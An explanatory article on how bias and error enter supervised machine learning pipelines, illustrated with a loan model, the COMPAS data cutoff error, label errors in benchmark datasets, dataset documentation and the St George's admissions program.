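# Where bias and error enter supervised machine learning and who is responsible for them

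## The stages of a supervised learning pipeline and who works on them

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from past cases whose answers someone has recorded. A bank, for example, has files on past borrowers and knows which of them repaid their loans. An algorithm searches those files for a rule, called the model, that connects what the bank knew about each borrower to whether they repaid, and the bank then applies the model to new applicants. Hospitals use the same method to detect disease, employers to rank candidates, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting the data to using the model's output in a decision. People make choices at every step, and any of those choices can introduce bias and error, so biased data alone seldom fully explains what went wrong.

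### A loan system from first records to final decision

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the pipeline with a hypothetical loan-approval system. A team first chooses the target population, the people the system is meant to cover, such as residents of one state or previous loan applicants. The team can rarely gather records on all of them, so it works with a subset called the development sample. For each person in the sample, it needs features and a label. Features are the recorded facts that the model takes as input, such as income, occupation, and debt history. The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, in this case whether the person paid back an earlier loan. Often the team uses an existing dataset instead of collecting its own, and so inherits choices that other people made.

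Preparation comes next and requires judgement. The team may estimate missing credit histories, combine detailed medical specialities into the single category "physician", and rescale income to run from 0 to 1. It also divides the cases. In Suresh and Guttag's example, 600 out of 1,000 go to training, 100 to comparing candidate models during development (the validation set), and 300 to a final check (the test set). Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. The split works only if the test set stays out of development. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, warn developers never to use the test set for decisions about the model.

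Training follows one instruction: among the available models, choose the one with the lowest average loss on the training cases. In symbols:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\, f(x_i)\big)$$

There are $n$ training cases, here 600, indexed by $i$. Borrower $i$ has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. A candidate model $f$ makes the prediction $f(x_i)$ for borrower $i$, and $\mathcal F$ is the family of candidates that the developer has chosen to search, for instance all neural networks of a certain design. The loss function $L$ scores how wrong a prediction is. The sum divided by $n$ is the average loss, and "arg min" selects the candidate with the smallest average loss, written $\hat f$. In practice, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce the average loss, rather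 than trying every candidate.

Squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$, compares each prediction $f(x)$ with the recorded label $y$. Suppose two borrowers repaid ($y = 1$) and a third defaulted ($y = 0$). A model that scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 has losses of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.36, an average of about 0.21. A second model that scores them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 averages about 0.07, so training selects it even though it does worse on the first borrower. The loss depends on the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct, so if the bank regularly recorded one kind of repaid loan as a default, the model with the lowest loss would reproduce the mistake.

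The bank wants good predictions for people who are not in its files. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes the expected loss on new cases as the average loss on the training cases plus the difference between the two, called the generalization gap. The algebra is trivial, but it separates the job of fitting old cases from that of checking that the fit carries over to new ones. A model that gives every applicant a score of 0 has essentially no gap but is useless. The test set provides an estimate of the loss on new cases, assuming they come from the same distribution as the old ones.

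The trained model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the bank lends. Applicants worry about false negatives, refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender may worry more about false positives, loans to people who will not repay. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 trades more of the former for fewer of the latter, and how to weigh the two is a decision about costs that the data cannot settle. (A developer who codes default as 1 swaps the two names, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

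At deployment, staff begin to use the score, usually through a screen that shows a recommended action. The applicants who now arrive, the use population, may differ from the development sample. Duarte and colleagues call a mismatch between training data and later cases distribution shift. They consider it more serious when the cases developers used to measure the model's performance differ from the cases people apply it to. Flawed training data may leave the bank with a worse model than it could have had, but an unrepresentative test misleads the bank about how well its model works.

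### Error, bias and kinds of harm

Any difference between a prediction and the truth is an error, and many errors are not caused by bias. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency, describes bias as systematic distortion, while random error may distort on any one occasion "but balances out on the average". A clerk who mistypes incomes at random overstates some and understates others. An application form with no field for self-employed earnings understates the income of every applicant who has both a wage and self-employed earnings, and collecting more forms would not correct this. Random error still harms the person it affects. NIST also cautions that the statistical definition does not cover the full range of risks, and one of the sources of harm below involves no inaccuracy in the data.

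"Bias" also has an unrelated technical use. Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, because without one it could not generalize beyond its training examples.

Following earlier work, Suresh and Guttag distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when certain people are denied an opportunity or a resource, as when a lender wrongly refuses a loan. Representational harm occurs when people are stigmatised or stereotyped. For example, word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Software built on them can repeat the stereotype even if it doesn't deny anyone an opportunity or a resource. Allocative harm gets most of the attention, partly because it is easier to measure.

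### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag sort the sources of harm by the stage at which they arise. They call each one a "bias" mainly because earlier writers did, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap. The table lists the sources in pipeline order, with an example of each from the loan system.

| Stage | Source | What goes wrong | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before collection | Historical bias | Accurate data about an unequal world lead to a harmful model | Past exclusion left one group with less wealth, and the model scores its members lower |
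| Choosing and sampling people | Representation bias | The sample holds too few cases of some people | Few rural borrowers appear in the files |
| Defining features and labels | Measurement bias | A recorded quantity tracks the real thing poorly, or differently across groups | A credit score misses years of rent paid on time |
| Designing the model | Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same feature means different things | A gap in earnings signals seasonal work for some, job loss for others |
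| Training | Learning bias | A modelling choice widens differences in performance | A model compressed to save cost loses the rarer patterns |
| Testing | Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not represent the use population | The model scores well on another lender's customers |
| Use | Deployment bias | People use the model for a problem it does not fit | Staff use a repayment score to set loan sizes |

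Other authors classify biases differently. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats four biases as basic: historical, measurement, representation and omitted variable bias. These all concern how data come about, so the list omits bad benchmarks and misused scores. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, adopt Suresh and Guttag's seven-part scheme and add biases that arise when a system retrieves documents or remembers users. However, they leave out evaluation bias and make labelling a separate category, whereas Suresh and Guttag count annotators' prejudices as measurement bias. Leaving out evaluation bias matters to anyone who uses the list as a checklist, since a faulty test can conceal all the other faults.

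### The pipeline as a chain of functions

Suresh and Guttag also write the pipeline in formal terms, which makes it easier to see what a given repair can reach:

$$(X_N, Y_N) \xrightarrow{\;s\;} (X_n, Y_n) \xrightarrow{\;r,\,t\;} (X'_n, Y'_n) \xrightarrow{\text{training}} f_{\text{actual}} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} d$$

The left side shows what the bank would ideally know about its target population of $N$ people: their real financial circumstances, $X$, and their real creditworthiness, $Y$. These are constructs, things one wants to know but may have no direct record of. Sampling, $s$, reduces the population to a development sample of $n$ people. Measurement then replaces each construct with a proxy, a quantity that someone can record. The function $r$ turns circumstances into recorded features $X'$, such as declared income, and $t$ turns creditworthiness into a recorded label $Y'$, such as repayment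 of an earlier loan. The bank would like a function $f_{\text{ideal}}$ from $X$ to $Y$, but training can only produce $f_{\text{actual}}$, from $X'$ to $Y'$. A separate function, $k$, computes the model's performance figures from test or benchmark data, which may come from a different collection process. Finally, $h$ combines the model's output for a new applicant with outside circumstances, such as a loan officer's judgement, to produce the decision $d$.

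Historical bias is already present in $X$ and $Y$, representation bias comes from the choice of population or from $s$, and measurement bias comes from $r$ and $t$. Aggregation and learning bias arise in $f$, evaluation bias in $k$ or its data, and deployment bias in $h$.

Two hypothetical projects show why it matters where bias or error enters the pipeline. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that it had too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker is hiring laboratory technicians and trains a model to predict from a résumé whether a candidate is suitable, using human assessors' ratings as the labels. The model is much less likely to rate women suitable. He also adds many more samples of women,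 but the retrained model behaves exactly as before.

The heart-attack detector and the hiring model both performed badly for women, and more data was collected to fix both. A better sample could fix the detector because its fault was in $s$, but the hiring model's fault was in $t$. Its labels recorded what assessors thought of women, so every additional résumé had the same distortion. A health system that predicts patients' costs instead of their medical needs also has this kind of fault. Collecting more of the same data is equally unlikely to fix historical bias, although a team can deliberately over-sample some cases so that the training data differ from the unequal world they came from.

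The two projects are thought experiments and on their own show only that the remedy can fail. Published tests support the same conclusion. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) surveys about 300 papers on particular stages of the pipeline and reports that larger datasets do not always reduce group differences in selection or error rates.

People who know the stages can still struggle to identify which one caused a harm. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course, a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline and then half an hour to analyse a harm in a field of their choice. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, which could lead to the co-worker's mistake. A team working on lending blamed the biases of developers. Some members of a team working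 on organ transplants described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ and others as predicting who *would*, so they confused the construct with the label. The study covered one class and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often working developers make these mistakes, though Black and colleagues say the results match their experience with practitioners in public policy.

### Who controls what

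Many people control parts of this chain. The people described by the data control the least. They can sometimes withhold a fact or correct a record, and a refused applicant can contest the decision if the lender provides a way to do so. Collectors decide whom to include and what to record, so they control $s$ and much of $r$. When the label is a judgement rather than an event such as a repayment, annotators supply it, usually under instructions and working conditions that others set. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2023 *Time* report on workers in Kenya whom a contractor paid less than two dollars an hour to label violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train safety classifiers. Dataset maintainers store and distribute the finished collection, choose what documentation accompanies it, and decide whether to correct or withdraw it when someone finds a fault.

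The developer, the organisation that builds the model, makes the most choices. It is also called the vendor when it sells the model, and the provider in EU law. Before any training, it must decide whether a model is worth building and then turn a practical aim into a prediction task. Black and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people and settles on predicting the probability of a missed payment. The developer therefore often chooses the label, even when the records belong to someone else. It often chooses the features, the family of models, the loss function and the tests as well.

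The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, chooses which decisions the score will inform, for which people, and often at what threshold. A bank that builds its own system is both developer and deployer. The staff who act on scores make the final decision in individual cases, at least formally. They can override a recommendation, but they can also defer to it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

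Auditors and regulators are outside the chain. An auditor can choose its own measures of performance, in effect its own $k$, but depends on the developer or deployer for access. A regulator can require tests, documents or changes and can penalise those who refuse. Who controls a choice does not by itself determine who should answer for the result, and theories of responsibility differ on how the two are related.

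A dispute over a real lending model involved several of these actors. Black and colleagues recount that in 2020 the consumer finance firm Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of Upstart's model. The NAACP was concerned about features tied to education, such as the name of the college an applicant had attended. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then built models from many different combinations of features and tested each for disparities. One model reduced the disparity with some loss of predictive performance, which Relman Colfax considered acceptable. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before the investigation ended.

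## Checking where the data came from and whom it covers

Before using an existing dataset, a developer needs to know who collected it and why, what rule determined which cases were included or excluded, what changed between collection and use, who assigned the labels, and whom the data leaves out. These checks follow the order in which the data was produced, and the early answers often help the developer decide where to look next.

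### Who collected the data, and for what purpose

RVL-CDIP, the standard test for software that sorts documents by type, contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents made public through litigation against US tobacco companies, and nobody chose its contents with machine learning in mind. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found identification codes from the litigation on 92% of the pages. A classifier that saw only features of these codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When they removed the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. An insurer's documents have no such codes, so a model that relies on the codes will do worse on those documents than its test score suggests. Anyone who knew the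 pages came from litigation would have had a reason to look for the codes.

Combining datasets from different sources is even riskier. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for developers, mentions a Covid-19 detector that ended up distinguishing adults from children because its data were mismatched. This can happen when infected and uninfected cases come from separate sources, one covering mostly adults and the other mostly children. The model can then get an excellent test score by using age alone.

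### Which rule admitted or dropped cases

COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had screened in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records up to April 1, 2016. It concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, disputed this, and the argument prompted a great deal of research on fairness, much of it using ProPublica's files. (The files count new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime.)

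ProPublica's main analysis required two years of follow-up for each person, so it should have left out anyone screened after April 1, 2014, whose record was shorter. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica left these people out only if they had not reoffended. Its rule kept anyone who had two years of follow-up *or* had reoffended within two years, which wrongly included 998 reoffenders screened after the cutoff.

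A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose a county screens 1,000 people, 600 of them early enough for two full years of follow-up. Of those 600, 216 reoffend within two years, or 36%. Of the 400 people screened too late, 96 have already reoffended by the time the records end. The faulty rule keeps those 96 and drops the other 304:

$$\frac{216}{600} = 36\% \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{216+96}{600+96} = \frac{312}{696} \approx 44.8\%$$

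Keeping all 400 would give a rate of 312 out of 1,000, or 31.2%, which is too low because some of the late group will reoffend after the records end. The simple remedy is to drop the whole late group, whether or not its members reoffended. When Barenstein did this with the real file, the two-year rate fell from 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214 people) to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216).

The error distorted some statistics badly and left others almost unchanged. In the table, a "high" score includes the medium category, as it did in ProPublica's analysis.

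| Statistic | ProPublica's file | With the cutoff applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year reoffending rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value: share of people with high scores who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value: share of people with low scores who did not | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with high scores | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with low scores | 37.4% | 37.3% |
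| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so 998 extra reoffenders cannot change it. The false negative rate is calculated only from reoffenders, so it could have changed, but 62% of the extra reoffenders had high scores, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders, so adding them made almost no difference. The predictive values are calculated from both groups, so they depend on how many of each the file contains.

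The correction does not change ProPublica's best-known finding, that among people who did not reoffend, 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had high scores. It has more effect on the figures that Northpointe preferred. Among people with high scores, the share who did not reoffend rises from 39% to 48%. Northpointe had used the same files in its reply and missed the mistake too.

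Barenstein thinks the practical importance of the error "may be limited", partly because Northpointe is unlikely to have made the same mistake when it built the score. That is fair for the original dispute, but the error matters more to someone who trains a new model on ProPublica's two-year file. The reoffending rate in that file is too high at all ten COMPAS score levels, so the model will learn to overestimate the probability of reoffending.

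Barenstein found the error by counting how many people were screened each week, separately for those who reoffended and those who did not. The data included no non-reoffenders screened after April 1, 2014, but reoffenders continued to appear until the end of the year. A developer can plot the same counts for any dataset with dates and labels, and should be suspicious if one label stops on a particular day while the other continues.

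Researchers still use the COMPAS data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) ranks it among the three most common datasets in fairness research. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) uses it to predict reoffending within two years and describes the two outcomes as balanced, which fits a reoffending rate of 45% better than one of 36%. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used it for the defendant profiles in an experiment on parole decisions. Reusing the data does not make a result wrong, since the cutoff is easy to correct and some statistics hardly need the correction. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) instead studies the time until reoffending in the larger group of about 10,000 people. This kind of analysis can include people with short records because it counts each person only for as long as the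 records cover them.

Researchers reuse the COMPAS data partly to compare new results with old ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts several serious criticisms of the data, including the lack of a reliable ground truth, but uses them because the method it improves on was first demonstrated on them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, cautions against treating the data as an all-purpose benchmark and cites advice not to use them to demonstrate new methods.

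### What changed between collection and use

ProPublica's cutoff was one of several processing steps. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, COMPAS scores were matched to court records by name and date of birth, so a misspelled surname could hide a later arrest and cause a reoffender to be labeled a non-reoffender. ProPublica also cut the full file from 11,757 people to 10,331 before it built the two-year version. Later users may start with data that others have processed further. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, for example, used a copy that another project had already processed and posted online. For each step, a developer should ask how many cases there were before and after, broken down by label, and why any were lost.

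Teams that use the same dataset can also process it differently. RVL-CDIP consists of images, so anyone whose model reads text must first extract it with optical character recognition (OCR) software. When Larson and Leach changed only the OCR software, accuracy moved by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Successive versions of LayoutLM, a family of document models, differ by less than one point. A published improvement of half a point could easily come from better text extraction.

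They checked one of their own changes more carefully. Nearly 16,000 pages contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, and they replaced these details with invented ones. They ran a classifier on 445 résumés before and after the replacement, and none of its predictions changed. The test covers only one classifier and one kind of document, but few datasets come with even this much evidence that a change was harmless.

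### Who assigned the labels

Annotators make random mistakes and systematic ones, and the two have different effects on a model. Suppose a company trains a model to detect abusive posts. Under squared loss, the best score a model can give to a certain type of post is the share of such posts that annotators labelled abusive. If a share $q$ of them is truly abusive and annotators flip 10% of all labels at random, that score is

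$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8\,q$$

A type of post that is abusive 5% of the time scores 0.14, and one that is abusive 60% of the time scores 0.58. The scores don't match the actual rates, but the more abusive type still ranks higher.

Suppose the annotators judge every post correctly, except that they mistake 30% of the harmless posts in one dialect for abuse. A model trained on their labels would score dialect posts that are abusive 5% of the time at $0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95 \approx 0.34$, and standard-language posts that are abusive just as often at 0.05. More labels from the same annotators would only make the 0.34 estimate more precise. A test wouldn't reveal the error if the same annotators had labelled the test set, because it would count the model's repetitions of their mistakes as correct.

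Disagreement between annotators is one warning sign. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports an agreement score (kappa) of 0.13 for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a hate-speech dataset that covers four countries. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. At 0.13, the label on a post depends heavily on who read it. The score doesn't show whether the annotators misread a dialect or had different ideas of what counts as hateful. To find out, a developer could ask fluent speakers to relabel a sample, then compare how often the original annotators wrongly labeled posts in each dialect as hateful. However, Biderman and Scheirer observe in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that in nearly all commonly used datasets, only one person labeled each item, so there is no disagreement to measure.

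Well-known test sets contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of them. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five people then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample where there were too many. Reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. It was about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, an image recognition collection. These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the labels that the algorithm passed. Most of the errors were systematic, and larger models reproduced them more faithfully than smaller ones. A developer who picks the model with the best score on such a test may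 therefore pick the one that best reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

Systematic errors are also harder for software to find. The usual detection methods train a model on the suspect labels and flag those that differ from its predictions, but a model given thousands of examples of the same mistake learns to reproduce it. Larson and Leach therefore had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, which took about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 31% in the letter category and 1.5% in the résumé category. The errors were also systematic, since 84% of the "letters" that received a new label were memos. The best published model scores 98.8% on this test, so its predictions must match most of the wrong labels too.

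The 31% figure depends partly on how one distinguishes a letter from a memo. The original creators published no definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after studying 16,000 pages, and they concede that the distinction is often unclear. Other datasets have faulty categories. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 11.9% of ImageNet's wildlife classes overlap with others, so even an expert could not choose a single correct label for some pictures.

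Annotators can also overlook things. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four image collections used to test whether software can locate objects, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Missing objects were the main error. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a driving dataset, and by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Those increases include tiny objects and areas that the original annotators had left out on purpose. In a stricter count, limited to larger objects on which the new annotators largely agreed, the missing objects amounted to 2.4% of the original total in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO. The stricter count is a fairer measure of the original annotators' work, but the wider count may matter more for a car that has to notice a distant pedestrian.

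Penquitt and colleagues also found that showing annotators a suggested class can influence the label they choose. In some of the datasets, annotators tended to confirm the suggestion. A developer should therefore ask who the annotators were and what they saw when they chose a label.

### Who is missing

Perfect labels do not help people whom the data leave out. Representation bias can arise in three ways, according to Suresh and Guttag.

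The team may choose the wrong target population. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later. Larger samples from the same place and time will not help, so the team has to collect data where and when it will use the model.

A model can perform poorly for a small group even when the target population is right and the sample is perfect. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a medical dataset covers adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Training minimises the average loss, so pregnant patients get only 5% of the weight. Cutting their loss from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the average by 0.01, about as much as cutting everyone else's loss by 0.0105. The group's size also makes testing difficult. A test set of 300 people would include about 15 pregnant patients, so a single extra mistake would raise their error rate by almost seven percentage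 points. The remedy is to collect more cases from the small group than its share of the population would supply, for both training and testing.

Sampling may also be uneven. A model of an infectious disease might be meant for all adults, but hospitals hold test results mainly for people ill enough to be referred for screening. Mild cases are then scarce in the data, even if they are common in the population. A developer can check for this by listing what had to happen for a person to appear in the dataset.

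ImageNet is the standard historical example of uneven geographic coverage. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) worked out the country of origin for some of its images. About 45% of these came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to mistake these for chain mail, a kind of armour. The people in Hyderabad found the pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the pictures that are hardest for software to classify.

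Suresh and Guttag treat ImageNet as a case of uneven sampling because they take its target population to be all natural images. Shankar and colleagues describe it as an academic benchmark and place the problem in its later adoption for other uses. On that view, a developer who applies it in Hyderabad has chosen the wrong target population. The model fails in the same way on either account, but responsibility for checking the data falls on ImageNet's creators in the first and on the developer in the second.

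Newer and much larger collections have similar gaps. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three collections that developers use to train image models. Of the English captions that named a place, 48.0% named one in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% one in Africa and 1.8% one in South America. Countries with a higher GDP tended to have more images (a correlation of 0.82). Language accounts for part of the gap, since South America's share was 26.4% among one collection's Spanish captions. A team that gathers only English captions therefore also affects which places its data covers, even if it doesn't intend to.

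Captions are an imperfect guide to location, since a count based on them misses a photograph of a house in Lagos if its caption names no place. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which audits five collections of images and text, likewise cautions that captions measure which places people mention rather than where they took the photographs.

### Datasheets and provenance records

A developer can make these checks only if somebody wrote down the answers. A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and records answers to a standard set of questions, 57 of them according to *CroissantMiner* (2026). Gebru and colleagues adapted the idea from the electronics industry. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists many of the questions, including who created the dataset and on whose behalf, whether it contains known errors or missing information, whether its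 processing could affect future uses, and which tasks it is unsuitable for.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected and altered them, and for what purpose. A datasheet summarises provenance for a whole dataset, but a more detailed record can show who assigned each label, when, and with what tool. Software can read some of these records directly. Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, has an extension for details such as collection methods and known biases. These details often exist only in the papers that introduced the datasets, so *CroissantMiner* was built to extract them automatically.

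This documentation tends to be more complete for popular datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The comparison cannot show whether good documentation attracts users or popular datasets have maintainers with more time to write it.

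Well-known datasets can also lack detailed provenance. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical imaging datasets, which averaged 8% on provenance. Three of the four recorded nothing about the origin of individual annotations. The low average is unsurprising, because *VIDS* proposes a new standard and scores the datasets against its own requirements, which older datasets had no reason to meet. The missing records still make it hard for a hospital to find out who marked a particular tumour.

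Evidence that documentation prevents errors is much weaker. Yang counted completed sections and *VIDS* checked whether information was present, but neither measured whether teams with better records made fewer mistakes. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* calls good documentation necessary but not sufficient. For example, the XTREMESPEECH dataset's documentation is exemplary except that it describes all four countries together, so a reader could easily assume that the Kenyan labels are as reliable as the rest.

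The COMPAS files suggest another limit of datasheets. ProPublica made its data public, and for three years researchers used the two-year file without reporting the missing cutoff. A datasheet that described the file as "defendants followed for two years" would have repeated the mistake. If it had given the number of people by screening date and outcome, or the exact rule with its "or", a careful reader might have caught the mistake, but only by checking how the cutoff was applied.

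### How early data problems compound

Errors at the start of the pipeline tend to do more harm as other work builds on them. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) call this a data cascade, a series of compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm later on. They interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI systems for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection and loan decisions. They report that 92% (49 people) had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% (24 people) had experienced two or more.

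The 92% comes from interviews with a small group of AI practitioners working in difficult settings, and it relies on their own accounts of what went wrong. Later papers sometimes quote it as if it described AI practitioners in general. The figure is good evidence that cascades happen in many kinds of project, but it is not a reliable estimate of how common they are across the industry.

Sambasivan and colleagues also describe data work as the least valued part of building AI. Black and colleagues found a similar imbalance in fairness research, which concentrates on the modelling stage even though many of the causes of unfairness lie earlier. An engineer who treats the dataset as given will try to fix a labelling fault by adjusting the model, and may spend months on it.

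RVL-CDIP shows how several faults can interact. Besides the wrong labels and the litigation codes, Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, such as the same form filled in with different values. Duplicates make a test easier, while wrong labels can penalise a correct answer. When Larson and Leach repaired all the faults together and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Fixing only the labels or only the duplicates would have left the other fault distorting the scores.

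Some labels now come from models instead of people. If a model with a systematic fault labels the next model's training data, it passes the fault on, and the dataset's original annotators may not know. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study, extends the idea of data quality to model-assigned labels, synthetic data and models that grade other models.

Problems in a dataset are also harder to fix when they are found late. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered automatically from the web, took its categories from a general list of English nouns that included racist and misogynistic slurs. Biderman and Scheirer recount that its creators withdrew it in 2020 after an outside investigation. The creators judged the collection too large, and the pictures too small, for anyone to find all the offensive material. By then more than 1,700 papers had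 cited the work that introduced it, and withdrawing the dataset could not change the models already trained on it.

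## Learning from records of past decisions

Much of the data used to train lending, hiring and policing models comes from decisions people made for other reasons. A bank has repayment records because its loan officers approved certain applicants, and a police force has arrest records because its officers patrolled certain streets. People often use the term "historically biased" for three separate problems with such data, each of which needs a different remedy.

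| Problem | In the loan system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias: the records are accurate, but the world they describe is unequal | Past exclusion left one group with less wealth, so its members really do default more often | Decide what to do with a correct prediction, or deliberately change the mix of training cases |
| Prejudiced decisions used as labels | The model learns to predict whether an officer approved the loan | Use an outcome that the officer did not judge, or have other people judge the cases again |
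| Selective labels: an earlier decision determined whose outcome anyone could record | The bank knows who repaid only among the people it approved | Obtain outcomes for some people whom the bank would have refused, or state assumptions about them |

### Accurate records of an unequal world

Suppose 85% of applicants from one group repay their loans and 75% from another, and the whole difference comes from savings. Lenders shut the second group out for decades, so its families have less to fall back on when someone loses a job. A model that scores the groups 0.85 and 0.75 on average makes no systematic error. If the bank lends only above 0.8, it will still turn away more of the second group, whose members then find it harder to build the savings that would have raised their scores. Checking the labels or collecting more files would not change this, because the figures are already accurate.

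Over-sampling, which Suresh and Guttag suggest for historical bias, suits some tasks better than others. Software that completes sentences about nurses works almost as well if it stops associating the word with women. But a lender that trains on an altered sample may overestimate some people's chances of repaying, and giving someone a loan they cannot repay is also a harm. The lender could instead keep the score and change how it uses it, for example by offering a smaller first loan, or by lowering the score required for a loan and accepting the extra losses.

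The developer first has to establish that the records are accurate, and cannot do so from the dataset alone, because a gap between groups looks the same in the data whether the groups really differ or somebody judged them differently. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about diagnoses and recommends consulting experts in the field, comparing the label with other outcomes, or running a dedicated study.

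### St George's: a program that copied its selectors

A program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London reproduced its staff's prejudices closely enough for someone to measure them. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), recounts how Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, developed the program to reduce the work of selecting interviewees. The school also hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

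Franglen wrote the program by hand, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he used past decisions as the labels and measured success by agreement with them, as in supervised learning. The selectors had been marking down women and people with non-European names. Without the same penalties, the program would have matched their gradings less well, so adjusting it to agree with them also made it discriminate.

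The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. At that rate, 60 more interviews would have produced about 40 offers.

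Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, described what happened there in a blog post more than thirty years later. Collier recalls that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and "saw nothing wrong". In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns that the program discriminated. According to an internal memo that Collier cites, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier, who was known for his work on discrimination, would not find out. Collier had meanwhile noticed a handwritten number on applicants' forms and sent the dean four letters about how the school selected students. He received one reply, which did not address his concerns, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program.

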